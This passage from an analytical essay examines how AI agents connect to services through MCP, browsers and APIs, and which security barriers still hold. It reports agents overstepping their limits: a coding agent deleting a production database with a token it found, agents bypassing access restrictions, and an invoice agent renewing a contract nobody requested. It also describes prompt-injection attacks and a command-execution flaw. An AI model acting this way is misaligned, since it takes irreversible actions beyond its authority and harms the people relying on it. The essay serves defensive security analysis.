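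Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated renting, adding costs for fully automated customers, and requiring a human check in sensitive settings. They concede that control by cloud companies and governments can make self-supporting agents rarer but cannot rule them out. Identity checks are also much weaker when a person helps the agent, because someone with a genuine passport and bank card can open the account and hand it over.

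## Agents that cross gaps without a protocol

A capable agent may not need a common protocol. If a service has no MCP server, the agent can read the service's API documentation and write the integration itself. If the service has no API either, the agent can open its website and click through it as a person would. On this view, incompatibility between systems was going to stop protecting people whether or not Anthropic released MCP, so it makes little sense to blame protocols for the loss of that protection.

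### The argument for universal interoperability

Marro and Torr (2026) make the fullest version of this argument in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, where their main concern is competition. A walled garden is an online service that makes it hard for users to take their data elsewhere or use a rival alongside it. Marro and Torr argue that so many services are closed because integrations are expensive to write and maintain, large platforms profit from customers who can't easily leave, and terms of service often forbid automated access. Agents don't settle the legal question, but Marro and Torr think they largely remove the other two obstacles.

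Marro and Torr base this on two observations. The first is that agents greatly reduce the work of integrating an API. To move appointments between two calendars, an agent can work out which fields correspond and write a short program that converts one format into the other. They cite RestGPT, a system that reads descriptions of an API's functions and writes the Python code to call them. Other software can then run such a program again without the model. In the earlier cost model, c falls even though nobody has agreed on a standard.

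Second, a sufficiently advanced agent can do anything on a computer that a person can do. Older programs for automating websites followed fixed scripts and broke when a button moved, whereas an agent can look for the button again. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, agents completed 8.87% of the tasks in 2023 and 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. If agents can use the website anyway, a platform gains little by withholding its API.

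This observation is hard to refute because any agent that fails can be described as not yet "sufficiently advanced". It also covers only skill, while some tasks require access. A person can approve a login on their phone, but an agent without access to that phone can't, however well it handles websites.

### How well agents use screens now

Results since January support Marro and Torr on most kinds of computer, though not all. On OSWorld, a test with 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, people originally completed 72.36% and the best model 12.24%. By July 2026 the leading agents exceeded 85% on a revised version, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). Long jobs were still difficult. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, the best agent fully completed only 20.6%.

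*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with a broader test. It gave nine models 300 tasks, with 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that combined a desktop computer with an Android phone. The agents saw only screenshots. A program then checked the files, records and accounts they left behind, so tasks that only looked finished on screen did not count. People needed an average of 67.5 steps per task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 68.5% across the seven groups of tasks, compared with 77.3% for people, but results varied widely by platform.

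| Platform | People | Best agent | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 95.8% (Gemini 4 Argon) | +21.2 |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | +10.6 |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | +8.7 |
| Desktop with Android phone | 83.3% | 83.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0 |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | −11.7 |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | −25.6 |
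| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) | −33.5 |

The web result matters most here because nearly every online service has a website. An agent that does better than people on websites doesn't need a compatible interface to use a service, provided it can log in. A service that exists only as an iPhone app is still partly protected because its interface is unfamiliar to agents. That protection may not last, since agents quickly went from 12% to over 85% on OSWorld's desktop tasks.

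The human score is a modest standard, since the people in the study had basic computer skills and had never seen the tasks. For 180 of the 300 tasks, the researchers built mock applications, including a bank, a shop and a travel site, so the scores are weak evidence of how an agent would cope with a real bank's login or its defences against automated visitors.

### The risks that Marro and Torr accept

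Marro and Torr acknowledge that this is risky. Prompt injection can make an agent reveal credentials or do something its user never requested. An agent may also match the wrong fields when it converts data between two services, or omit an important one, and corrupt the records without anyone noticing. People who only monitor an automated system become worse at stepping in when it fails. The company that makes the agent could become the new gatekeeper and steer users toward services that pay it. A spam program called AkiraBot has already used OpenAI's models to write its messages, bypassed CAPTCHAs and spammed more than 80,000 websites.

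Marro and Torr still favour universal interoperability, partly because they expect large benefits. A small firm could connect to the major services almost at once, a company could switch suppliers when one fails, and people could leave a platform without losing their data or contacts. They also think the change will come anyway, so the choice is whether it happens with safeguards. This second reason supports building safeguards early, but it does not show that the change is good. Someone who expected more harm than benefit could agree that the change is coming and still want to slow it down.

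Marro and Torr also consider a more cautious policy of confining agents to narrow tasks that a person has approved, but they reject it because it would give up much of the flexibility that makes agents useful. Instead, they propose that each agent carry a signed permission document listing which parts of a service it may use, how often, and what it may do with the data. A separate program would check every action against the document before the agent took it, and another would halt the agent or reverse its actions if something went wrong. They think the main difficulty would be making the checking program fast while keeping false alarms rare.

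So even these advocates of removing technical barriers want to replace them with explicit permissions. They also note that APIs usually have standard ways to limit what a program may do and how often, but there is no standard way to specify which buttons an agent may press on a web page. An agent working in a browser where the user has already signed in to a bank can try anything the user could do there, including making a payment.

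This strengthens the case against blaming protocols. A company that bans MCP but lets its staff use browser agents may give those agents more access than narrowly scoped MCP tokens would have allowed.

### A production database deleted in one call

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane. He wrote it about a day later, while still dealing with the damage and angry with his suppliers. His hosting company, Railway, has since confirmed the central facts but disputes part of his explanation.

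According to Crane, the agent was the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It went wrong in four steps:

1. The agent encountered a credential mismatch that stopped its work.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
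3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send one deletion request to Railway's API. The volume held the production data, which was gone in nine seconds.

Crane writes that Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the newest backup he could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

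The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user requested them. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but whatever the cause, the rules didn't prevent the deletion because they were only text for the model to read and no program enforced them.

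The agent did not need a common tool protocol for any of this. It sent Railway the same kind of web request that scripts send all the time, and Railway treated it like any other. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms on Railway's behalf that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. A narrower token would have stopped the agent, however good it was at writing requests.

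Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a more limited token. Crane says that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make this option obvious. As he describes them, these limits control where a token works but not which actions it allows, and the job called for a token that could only change domains. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one for managing the production service's domains might not have, because it would have needed access to production.

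Railway did offer an MCP server at the time. Abdelwahab writes that users sign in to it through the browser and choose which projects the agent may manage, and that its tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. An agent limited to that server and a staging project would have had much less power than the one that deleted the database. But a coding agent that can read files and run commands could ignore the MCP server and use an old token it finds on the same machine, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he writes that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". Crane thinks the MCP server inherits the weak permissions he complains about.

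After the incident, Railway (2026) began waiting 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its API, so that customers can undo them. Its dashboard, the website that people use, already had this delay, but the agent had used the API, the only route without it.

### Workarounds in companies and in testing

People who build agents describe behaviour similar to the PocketOS case. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from 12 organizations who build software engineering agents, then surveyed 80 more. One interviewee described an agent in a live system that was not allowed to broadcast messages. It spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got past the restriction. Another recalled an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of context space, lost their instructions and deleted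 the user's home directory.

Each story is one person's recollection, so neither shows how common such behaviour is. The interviews are more informative about why companies allow it. Some teams were reluctant to add safeguards that might make their agents less effective, even when they recognized the danger. One practitioner said, "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed."

Of the surveyed practitioners who rated the approach, 80.8% considered it effective to enforce limits on high-risk actions outside the prompt, for example through least privilege, isolation, or human approval before certain calls. The study did not test whether those limits work, but the practitioners' view fits the PocketOS case, in which written instructions failed and an enforced limit was missing.

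Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes related cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. It submitted a sensitive form in one type of case and worked around access restrictions in others. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That measure works even if the next model is no better at respecting restrictions.

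### Effort and authority

In all these cases, it helps to separate barriers of effort, which make an action laborious, from barriers of authority, which make a system refuse the action unless the requester has permission. A missing integration is a barrier of effort, and a token's scope is a barrier of authority.

Barriers of effort and barriers of authority can each be deliberate or incidental. A CAPTCHA is deliberate, but it is a barrier of effort because any program that can solve the puzzle gets through. If an administrator has never got round to granting a permission, its absence is an incidental barrier of authority.

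Barriers that only take effort to cross weaken as agents improve. An agent that writes code quickly can build a missing integration, and one that handles websites well can work without an API. Limits on what an agent is authorized to do don't depend on its skill in the same way. A service that checks tokens properly will reject a deletion request made with a read-only token, whether it comes from a crude script or the best model available.

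That protection works only if the permission is narrow, something other than the model enforces it, and the agent cannot find a broader credential nearby. The token at PocketOS was not narrow. When a broader credential is within reach, the only remaining obstacle is the effort of looking for it. A software flaw likewise leaves only the effort of finding it. The restriction on broadcasting messages held for nearly an hour, until the agent found a vulnerability, and a more capable agent might have found it in minutes. Better agents will therefore get past some barriers of authority too, wherever the enforcement is faulty.

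The objection about capable agents therefore applies to some incidental barriers much more than to others:

- Integration work and incompatible interfaces are almost entirely matters of effort. Agents would have worn them down without MCP, and on websites they largely have.
- Separate logins combine the two. Clicking through twenty sign-in pages takes effort, but an agent with no password, token or open browser session has no authority to use the account.
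- Sign-up forms take effort to fill in. An identity check is supposed to test authority, but if an agent can forge a convincing document, the check becomes one more test of skill.

The case against blaming protocols is thus strong for MCP's basic function, connecting agents to tools. Agents were still poor at using screens when Anthropic released MCP in 2024, so it probably gave them dependable access to many services a year or two earlier than they would otherwise have had it. The case is much weaker for shared sign-in and automatic account creation. However capable an agent becomes, an administrator or a user still has to grant it an employee's permissions or a user's payment method, and the new protocols make it easy to grant many at once.

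### What slower routes still buy

Barriers of effort may still be useful after agents learn to cross them, because the alternative routes are slower. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of computer-using agents, cites a 2025 test in which agents took longer than people on the same desktop tasks. An agent that works through a screen has to examine a new image, choose an action and wait for the page to respond, perhaps dozens of times. With a suitable tool, it might need only one call.

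The difference is greatest when an agent has to repeat an action many times. The sales agent imagined earlier needed about eleven hours to open 40,000 customer records. Clicking through a website at ten seconds per record would take it more than four and a half days, which would give the company more time to notice. Slowness alone would have done little to stop the PocketOS agent, which had only one deletion to make. The dashboard would have helped because Railway had deliberately built a 48-hour delay into it.

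Clumsiness also causes errors, which can stop a misbehaving agent. The best agent in the test by Shen and colleagues failed at more than half of the iPhone tasks, so an attacker who hijacked it there would often fail too. But the same errors harm users who have not been attacked. In the mock banking application, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In the travel application, an agent made five bookings but duplicated one and left out another. A well-designed payment API can detect a repeated request and ignore it, while a website may process a second click as a second payment. A company that forces its agents to use screens may therefore see fewer successful attacks but more mistakes. Since agents do legitimate work far more often than they follow an attacker's instructions, the added mistakes could easily do more harm than the prevented attacks would have.

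When an agent takes the slower route through a website, the user can watch it and stop it if it opens the wrong page. This is harder when the agent works through calls between programs. But the website route may leave less useful records. An MCP call includes the tool's name, so a gateway can block or log it, while a record of clicks at points on a screen takes more work to interpret. The website may also record everything under the user's name, with no sign that an agent was involved.

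Somebody also has to read the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. They happened during security tests that were supposed to run without internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident of similar severity.

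Full records existed for about seven months before anyone recognized what one of them contained. Anthropic could then notify the affected organization, but it was too late to stop the agent. Railway's delay works better in this respect because it applies to the dangerous action itself. The owner has two days to notice a missing database and restore it, while the agent's other work continues at full speed.

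## Shared flaws, shared fixes and the case for diversity

Incompatible interfaces may not stop a capable agent, but they used to limit the reach of security flaws. When every product had hand-written integrations, a flaw in one of them usually affected only that product, and an attacker who had found a way in had to start again at the next company. A common protocol weakens this incidental barrier too, because many products now run the same code.

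Few developers write their own code to send and read MCP messages. Most import a software development kit (SDK) or a framework built on one. A flaw in an SDK can therefore affect every product that includes it, even if the product's makers have never looked at the SDK, and a flaw in the specification can affect all the SDKs.

Changes to shared code also spread quickly. Kale notes that all four of MCP's top-tier SDKs supported the July 2026 revision by the end of its first day.

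### A command field that runs anything

The best-known example is in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which OX Security published on 15 April 2026. It concerns stdio, the transport MCP uses for servers on the user's own machine. Such a server must be running before the host can use it, so the host reads a command like `python myapp.py` from its configuration, runs it, and exchanges messages with the program it started.

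The SDK does not check what the command does. If the configuration contains a command to delete files, the SDK runs it and then reports an error because no server replied, but the files are already gone. This does no harm while only the machine's owner can write the configuration. But some products let other people supply part of it, for instance through a web form for adding servers. Anyone who can use that form can run commands on the product's computers.

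OX found four ways to exploit this:

- Some web tools accepted commands from strangers. LangFlow, which IBM owns, gave a session token to anyone who opened the page, and OX found more than 915 copies of it on the public internet.
- Some products had filters that OX could bypass. Flowise allowed only certain commands, but one of them was `npx`, which launches software packages and has an option for running any other command.
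- Prompt injection could change the configuration of a code editor. In Windsurf, a malicious web page could make the agent add a server to its own list, and the new entry's command ran without the user approving it.
- Nine of eleven MCP directories accepted a harmless test server from OX, which could have been a malicious one.

The flaw passed through several layers of software. OX Security reports that LangChain's MCP adapter, a component for building agents, hands the command to the SDK unchanged. So a product built on the adapter has the same weakness unless its maker adds a check.

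OX ran commands on six live platforms, sent maintainers over 30 reports, and counted at least ten resulting entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities. It also estimated that the flaw affected software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 installations in all. The last figure is extrapolated from the public servers, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. That makes it much weaker evidence than the commands OX ran on the six platforms.

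OX had no single attack that worked on every platform, even though the platforms shared a flaw. Each one connected to servers in its own way, so the researchers had to study them separately. Letta's web form, for example, offered only remote connections. The researchers found in the source code that Letta also accepted local ones, so they intercepted their own request and changed the connection type. Because products differ, an attacker still has to do some work on each one, though the attacker knows what to look for.

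### Whose flaw was it?

OX reports that Anthropic declined to change the protocol, calling the behaviour a "secure default" and leaving developers to check the input. VentureBeat points out that this wording comes from OX, and that the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected". Nine days after OX first contacted it in January 2026, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio.

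Anthropic's position is reasonable as a description of stdio, whose purpose is to start programs. Anyone authorized to edit the configuration can already run programs on that machine. If the SDK restricted the command, it would either block some legitimate servers or still let an attacker put harmful instructions inside a permitted program. According to the Model Context Protocol's security policy, the transport "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine the program it starts.

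Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, partly agrees. He told Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, that the problem looks more like applications failing to check their input than a bug in the protocol. But he expects mistakes to persist for years as a result of Anthropic's decision, because the fix has to be made at thousands of integration points.

OX suggested that the SDK run only commands from a list the developer had approved, or require the developer to turn on a setting called `allow_unsafe_command_execution`. It says a change in the official SDKs would have instantly protected every downstream project. Its own attack on Flowise is a reason to doubt this, since Flowise had a list of allowed commands and OX got past it in one step.

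The setting is the better proposal, although it would not block an attack by itself. A developer would have to type the word "unsafe" before passing a stranger's text to the command field, and some would stop to think. Adding the setting would require a small change to each SDK and one line in each affected product, which seems like little work compared with more than 30 separate reports.

### How many flaws are shared?

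*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) searched the public register for MCP flaws disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. The search returned 119 records, but most were about something else with the same initials, such as Linux drivers, and only 24 were kept. The paper rates 21 of these as critical or high in severity.

Eleven of the flaws were in servers, eight in clients and five in SDKs. Eighteen involved a failure to check input, four involved poor access control and three involved a gap in the protocol itself, with some flaws counted under two causes. Most were therefore ordinary programming mistakes in one product that the same programmers could have made while writing a custom integration.

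Only five of the flaws were in SDKs, but they may matter disproportionately. Until version 1.24.0, the TypeScript SDK left a well-known protection off by default. Without it, a malicious web page could redirect its domain name to the visitor's own computer and reach an MCP server running there. Developers who had made no mistake passed this flaw on to their users, but they could remove it by updating the SDK. He and colleagues conclude that an hour of security work on an SDK protects more people than an hour spent on any single application.

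A sample of 24 is small, and the register contains only flaws that somebody found and reported. One determined team can substantially change what it shows, as OX did two months after the sample ended.

Different people write the SDKs in different programming languages, so their code varies. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, examined how this variety affects security. They counted 275 clauses in the mid-2025 specification and found that only 59 (21.5%) were unconditional requirements. The rest were recommendations, options or conditional requirements, so two SDKs can follow the specification and still behave differently.

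Yang and colleagues' program combined conventional code analysis with a language model to look for clauses that the ten official SDKs did not implement. It found 1,270 gaps and classed 1,265 of them as exploitable. A test that rejects only five gaps does not separate dangerous ones from harmless ones very well, so the count of exploitable gaps is no guide to the danger. The maintainers' response is more convincing. They acknowledged 20 of the 26 reports that the researchers submitted and gave five of them high priority.

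In the paper's main example, the TypeScript SDK notifies the client when a server's tools change, while the Python SDK doesn't. Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server built with the Python SDK could rewrite a tool's description without anyone noticing. But the attacker controls the server, so they could remove the notification from the TypeScript version too. The difference is a bigger risk for honest developers, who may assume that a safeguard they saw in one SDK exists in the other.

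MCP implementations therefore already vary a good deal despite the protocol's common rules, and much of that variation is in which safeguards each SDK omits. In response, the maintainers have invited Yang and colleagues to contribute their tool to a shared set of conformance tests, which would make the SDKs more alike.

### The older dispute over monoculture

Security researchers argued about uniform software long before MCP. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Bace and colleagues warned that Microsoft Windows had become a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. Nearly every desktop computer ran Windows, so a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could use a single flaw to spread almost everywhere. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in any critical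 industry. The publisher was a trade association that had long opposed Microsoft, but the argument does not depend on its source.

Birman and Schneider (2009) replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* that diversity protects against only some attacks. It helps against attacks on flaws in the software's code but does little against those that exploit careless settings, such as a default password. It may even make the second kind easier, because administrators manage one familiar system better than five. The findings on MCP servers with no login mostly concern careless settings, and a second protocol would add another set of login rules that developers could overlook.

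Birman and Schneider recommended using a program to automatically vary the copies of one product, rather than relying on several competing products. Operating systems do this by loading parts of a program at random places in memory, so that an attack written for one copy usually crashes another. The maker still has only one codebase to repair.

The case for diversity also assumes that separately written programs fail in different ways. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on one million test inputs.

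The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 130 if the failures had been independent. On a few inputs, as many as eight failed at once. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem without copying from each other.

### Ten systems with one chance in twenty

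Suppose each of ten systems has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. If all ten run the same software, either all of them have the flaw or none do, so the chance that all ten are flawed is 5%. If their flaws are independent, that chance falls to 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Knight and Leveson's results suggest a case between these two. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the specification contains a trap, each team has a 50% chance of falling into it, and the teams make no other mistakes. Each system still has a 5% chance of being flawed, but the flaws now tend to occur together.

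| | Same software | Different software, shared traps | Different software, independent flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two particular systems both fail | 5% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| All ten fail | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| At least one of the ten fails | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Average number of flawed systems | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whether diversity helps depends on how many systems an attacker has to defeat. Barriers are in series when the attacker must get past every one. For example, a payment might need approval from the host, then a gateway, then the payment service. Using two different barriers instead of two identical ones lowers the chance that both are flawed from 5% to between 0.25% and 2.5%.

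Diversity increases the risk when one way in is enough for an attacker. If a company lets ten departments choose ten different agent applications with access to the same customer database, the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 5% to between 10% and 40%. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle is in the same position as the attacker, since it needs only one of the ten applications to let it through.

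Geer and colleagues were worried about the risk to a whole society rather than to a single company. If ten hospitals each run one system, each has a 5% risk of failure whether or not the others use the same software. But if they use different software, all ten are very unlikely to fail on the same day, so those still working can take the others' patients. Diversity is valuable even though the average number of failures stays the same.

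### Three harnesses, one weak phase

A harness is the program around the model that manages its tools, stored information and permissions, which is close to what MCP calls a host. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested three of them: OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes. They wrote 128 cases in which a user asks for something ordinary, while a file, message or other material that the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction. They ran each case three times in a sealed environment and used a language model to judge the results. Four models ran on all three harnesses, with these attack success rates:

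| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| Average | 55.2% | 33.0% | 42.4% |

The cases cover six phases of an agent's work, from setting up connections to recovering from an incident. On all three harnesses, attacks succeeded most often, on average, during setup, when the agent was handling credentials, policies and similar settings. A harmful change to a setting looks much like the work the user requested. Separate teams seem to have had trouble with the same difficult part, which resembles Knight and Leveson's finding.

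The resemblance is only suggestive, though. Knight and Leveson compared the programs on identical inputs, while an average for each phase doesn't show whether the same attacks defeated all three harnesses. For GLM-5.2, the averages are compatible with about 1.6% of attacks succeeding on all three if failures were independent, or 12.6% if they overlapped as much as possible. The comparison also uses the same model in all three harnesses, so a shared weakness might come from the model.

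The choice of harness mattered a great deal in these tests. The same model was 4.3 times as vulnerable on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. At these rates, a company that divided its agents equally among the three harnesses would face an average attack success rate of 43.5%, compared with 33% if it ran them all on Nanobot. An attacker who could choose which agents to target would succeed more often by picking those on OpenClaw.

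Despite Nanobot's advantage, agents on it completed about 88% of the users' tasks, compared with 95% or 96% on the other two. MiniMax M3 was also safest on Hermes rather than Nanobot, so a company would have to test the combination it planned to use. Still, testing three combinations and adopting the best is better than running all three for the sake of variety.

### What diversity costs

Every additional implementation is more code to secure. If the number of competent reviewers stays the same, each implementation also gets less of their time, which can cancel the benefit of diversity. For example, 1,000 hours of review might reduce the chance of a serious flaw in a single SDK to 1%, but dividing those hours among ten SDKs might leave each with a 5% chance.

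The chance that at least one is flawed then rises from 1% to as much as 40%. Even for two barriers in series, using the well-reviewed common SDK for both gives a joint failure rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for two different SDKs that tend to share flaws. Different SDKs do better only if their flaws are close to independent, which would lower the rate to 0.25%. The hours and percentages are invented, but anyone who proposes to divide a security budget this way needs a reason to expect independence.

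Repairs also take longer when many separate teams have to make them. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026 and tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers. They acknowledged it directly on 18 March, 66 days after the report. Windsurf's security team had not responded when OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan spoke to Muncaster.

MCP's official SDKs have a better arrangement. When maintainers of one SDK receive a report of a flaw, they check whether the others have it too and try to publish the fixes together. Each product must still adopt the new version, but administrators at least have a patched version to request.

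A change to a shared protocol can remove a weakness from every compliant product and also give all of them a new one. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports on the network company Akamai's analysis of the protocol's July revision. The revision ended server-initiated prompts, which attackers could abuse, but Akamai also warned that security controls can fail when a request's header doesn't match its body.

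Putting different products in series can create flaws that neither has alone. Suppose a request names a harmless tool in the header and a dangerous one in the body. A gateway that reads only the header would approve the request, and a server that reads only the body would then run the dangerous tool. The server can prevent this by rejecting any request whose header and body name different tools.

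### Would different protocols slow an agent?

Separate protocols would probably do little to slow a capable agent. The host's developers normally hide the protocol from the model, which sees a list of tool names and descriptions whichever protocol is used. If no adapter exists, the agent can often translate between the interfaces or use the service's website.

They would also do little against prompt injection. A hidden instruction such as "send this file to the following address" is written in ordinary language and works with any mail tool the agent has. The automatic variation that Birman and Schneider recommend has the same limitation. A host could give its tools random names to defeat attack text that relies on an exact name, but the model would still match a plain request to the right description.

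Different protocols would slow only attackers who exploit flaws in code, such as with a worm that spreads through one SDK. This danger is real, and a single flaw could do more damage as more companies depend on a few SDKs. But different implementations of the same protocol would be enough to slow these attackers, and MCP's ten official SDKs already provide some of that variety without making users give up compatibility.

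Someone would also have to keep the protocols separate. Product makers have little reason to do so, because their customers want tools that work together. A government could set a limit like the 50% that Geer and colleagues proposed, but people would build bridges between the protocols for the same reasons they adopted MCP, and capable agents would help them. The government would then have to ban the bridges too. Keeping protocols incompatible for safety is therefore a bad idea, since it would burden every user and hardly restrain the agents.

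Where a request must pass several barriers in a row, it is worth paying for a few deliberate differences between them. A bank could require the gateway that approves payments to share no code with the application that runs its agents. It would have to pay a second supplier, install two sets of updates, and test what happens when the two products interpret a request differently. That expense is sensible for payments or for deleting production data, but excessive for reading a calendar.

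The bank should also prefer checks that work in different ways over two versions of the same check. Two models that read messages for signs of an attack may both accept the same persuasive text, just as the students' programs failed on the same difficult inputs. A payment service that refuses any transfer above $500 doesn't read the text, so it will reject a $5,000 transfer however persuasive the message was.

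## Segmentation as a deliberate replacement

A payment service's $500 limit applies no matter what the agent has read, and an organization can put similar limits around everything an agent uses. Security engineers call this segmentation, which means dividing systems, tools or sessions so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Missing integrations used to create these divisions by accident. Once a common protocol connects the parts, the organization has to choose the divisions itself. It can place them at four points: the network, the agent's credentials, the set of tools in a session, and the data that passes between sessions.

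The supplier task described earlier is a good test. An agent with a search tool, a file reader and a mail tool reads a web page, and instructions hidden in the page make it email a private file to an attacker.

### Network limits

A network limit controls which machines the agent's programs can contact. The operator usually runs the agent in a container, a closed-off environment on a computer, and sets up a firewall with a list of permitted destinations. The firewall applies the list to everything in the container, including shell commands. If the agent is instructed to upload a file to an attacker's website, the upload therefore fails whichever program attempts it.

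The same limit would not stop the email, because the company's mail server has to be on the list and will deliver to any address. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found this weakness when they attacked four agents that people run on their own machines. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. Only NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a container and filters its outgoing connections, refused to fetch an arbitrary web address. But all four, including NemoClaw, sent messages to people the attacker had chosen.

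An agent that can call one server on the company's private network and another on the public internet can also carry data between them, even if a firewall blocks any direct connection. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) concludes that network isolation gives limited protection once an agent can communicate with several servers.

A network limit may not actually be in force, as in the misconfigured security tests where Claude models broke into real systems. An operator can test the limit by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside the container before the agent starts.

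### Credential limits

A credential limit determines what a service will accept from the agent, and the service enforces it by checking each token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends creating a token for each task and exchanging it for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and action. A separate program can store the longer-lived credentials and keep them out of the model's context.

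For the supplier task, one token might let the agent read a single folder, and another might let it save email drafts but not send them. A hijacked agent could then open only the notes in that folder, and any text it stole would go into a draft that the user can read before sending.

This fails if a broader credential is within reach, as it was at PocketOS. Pirch and colleagues tried to collect stored credentials from their four agents and succeeded only with OpenClaw, which does not confine its tools by default. The other three confined them in some way.

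Segmentation also fails if a token remains valid after the task ends. OpenAI points out that revoking the token does not stop work already under way, so incident responders have to end the task as well as revoke its credentials.

Even a well-chosen scope specifies actions, not purposes. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The company would need a separate approval step for new commitments, because the payment service cannot distinguish a renewal from an ordinary invoice.

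### The Rule of Two

The host can also limit which tools share a session. The best-known guide to doing this is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year. It says that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
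- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a record or making a payment. The rule therefore covers sabotage as well as the data theft that Willison's lethal trifecta describes. If a task needs all three properties and cannot be split into sessions with fresh contexts, a person has to supervise it or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

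Developers can often satisfy the rule by narrowing a tool instead of removing it. Meta's example is an email assistant, which naturally has all three properties. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, run it in a test environment without real data, or require a person to approve any draft to an untrusted recipient. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests refusing web addresses that the agent composed itself. This would stop the agent from leaking private text by hiding it in an address it asks a search tool to fetch.

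An agent may also switch between permitted pairs during a session. It could start with internet access and no private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta specifies that this switch is one-way. If the host turned communication back on, an agent with both the attacker's text and the private data in its context could send the data out.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that one permitted pair is unsafe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. It could, for example, post abuse on a public forum if a web page contained instructions to do so. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity, which is much of its appeal.

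The rule also does little to prevent mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. Meta's examples of permitted designs include a coding agent that can change production systems but reads only trusted text. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had the same powers, and Crane's account mentions no hostile instructions. An agent in a session like that one could satisfy the Rule of Two and still delete the database.

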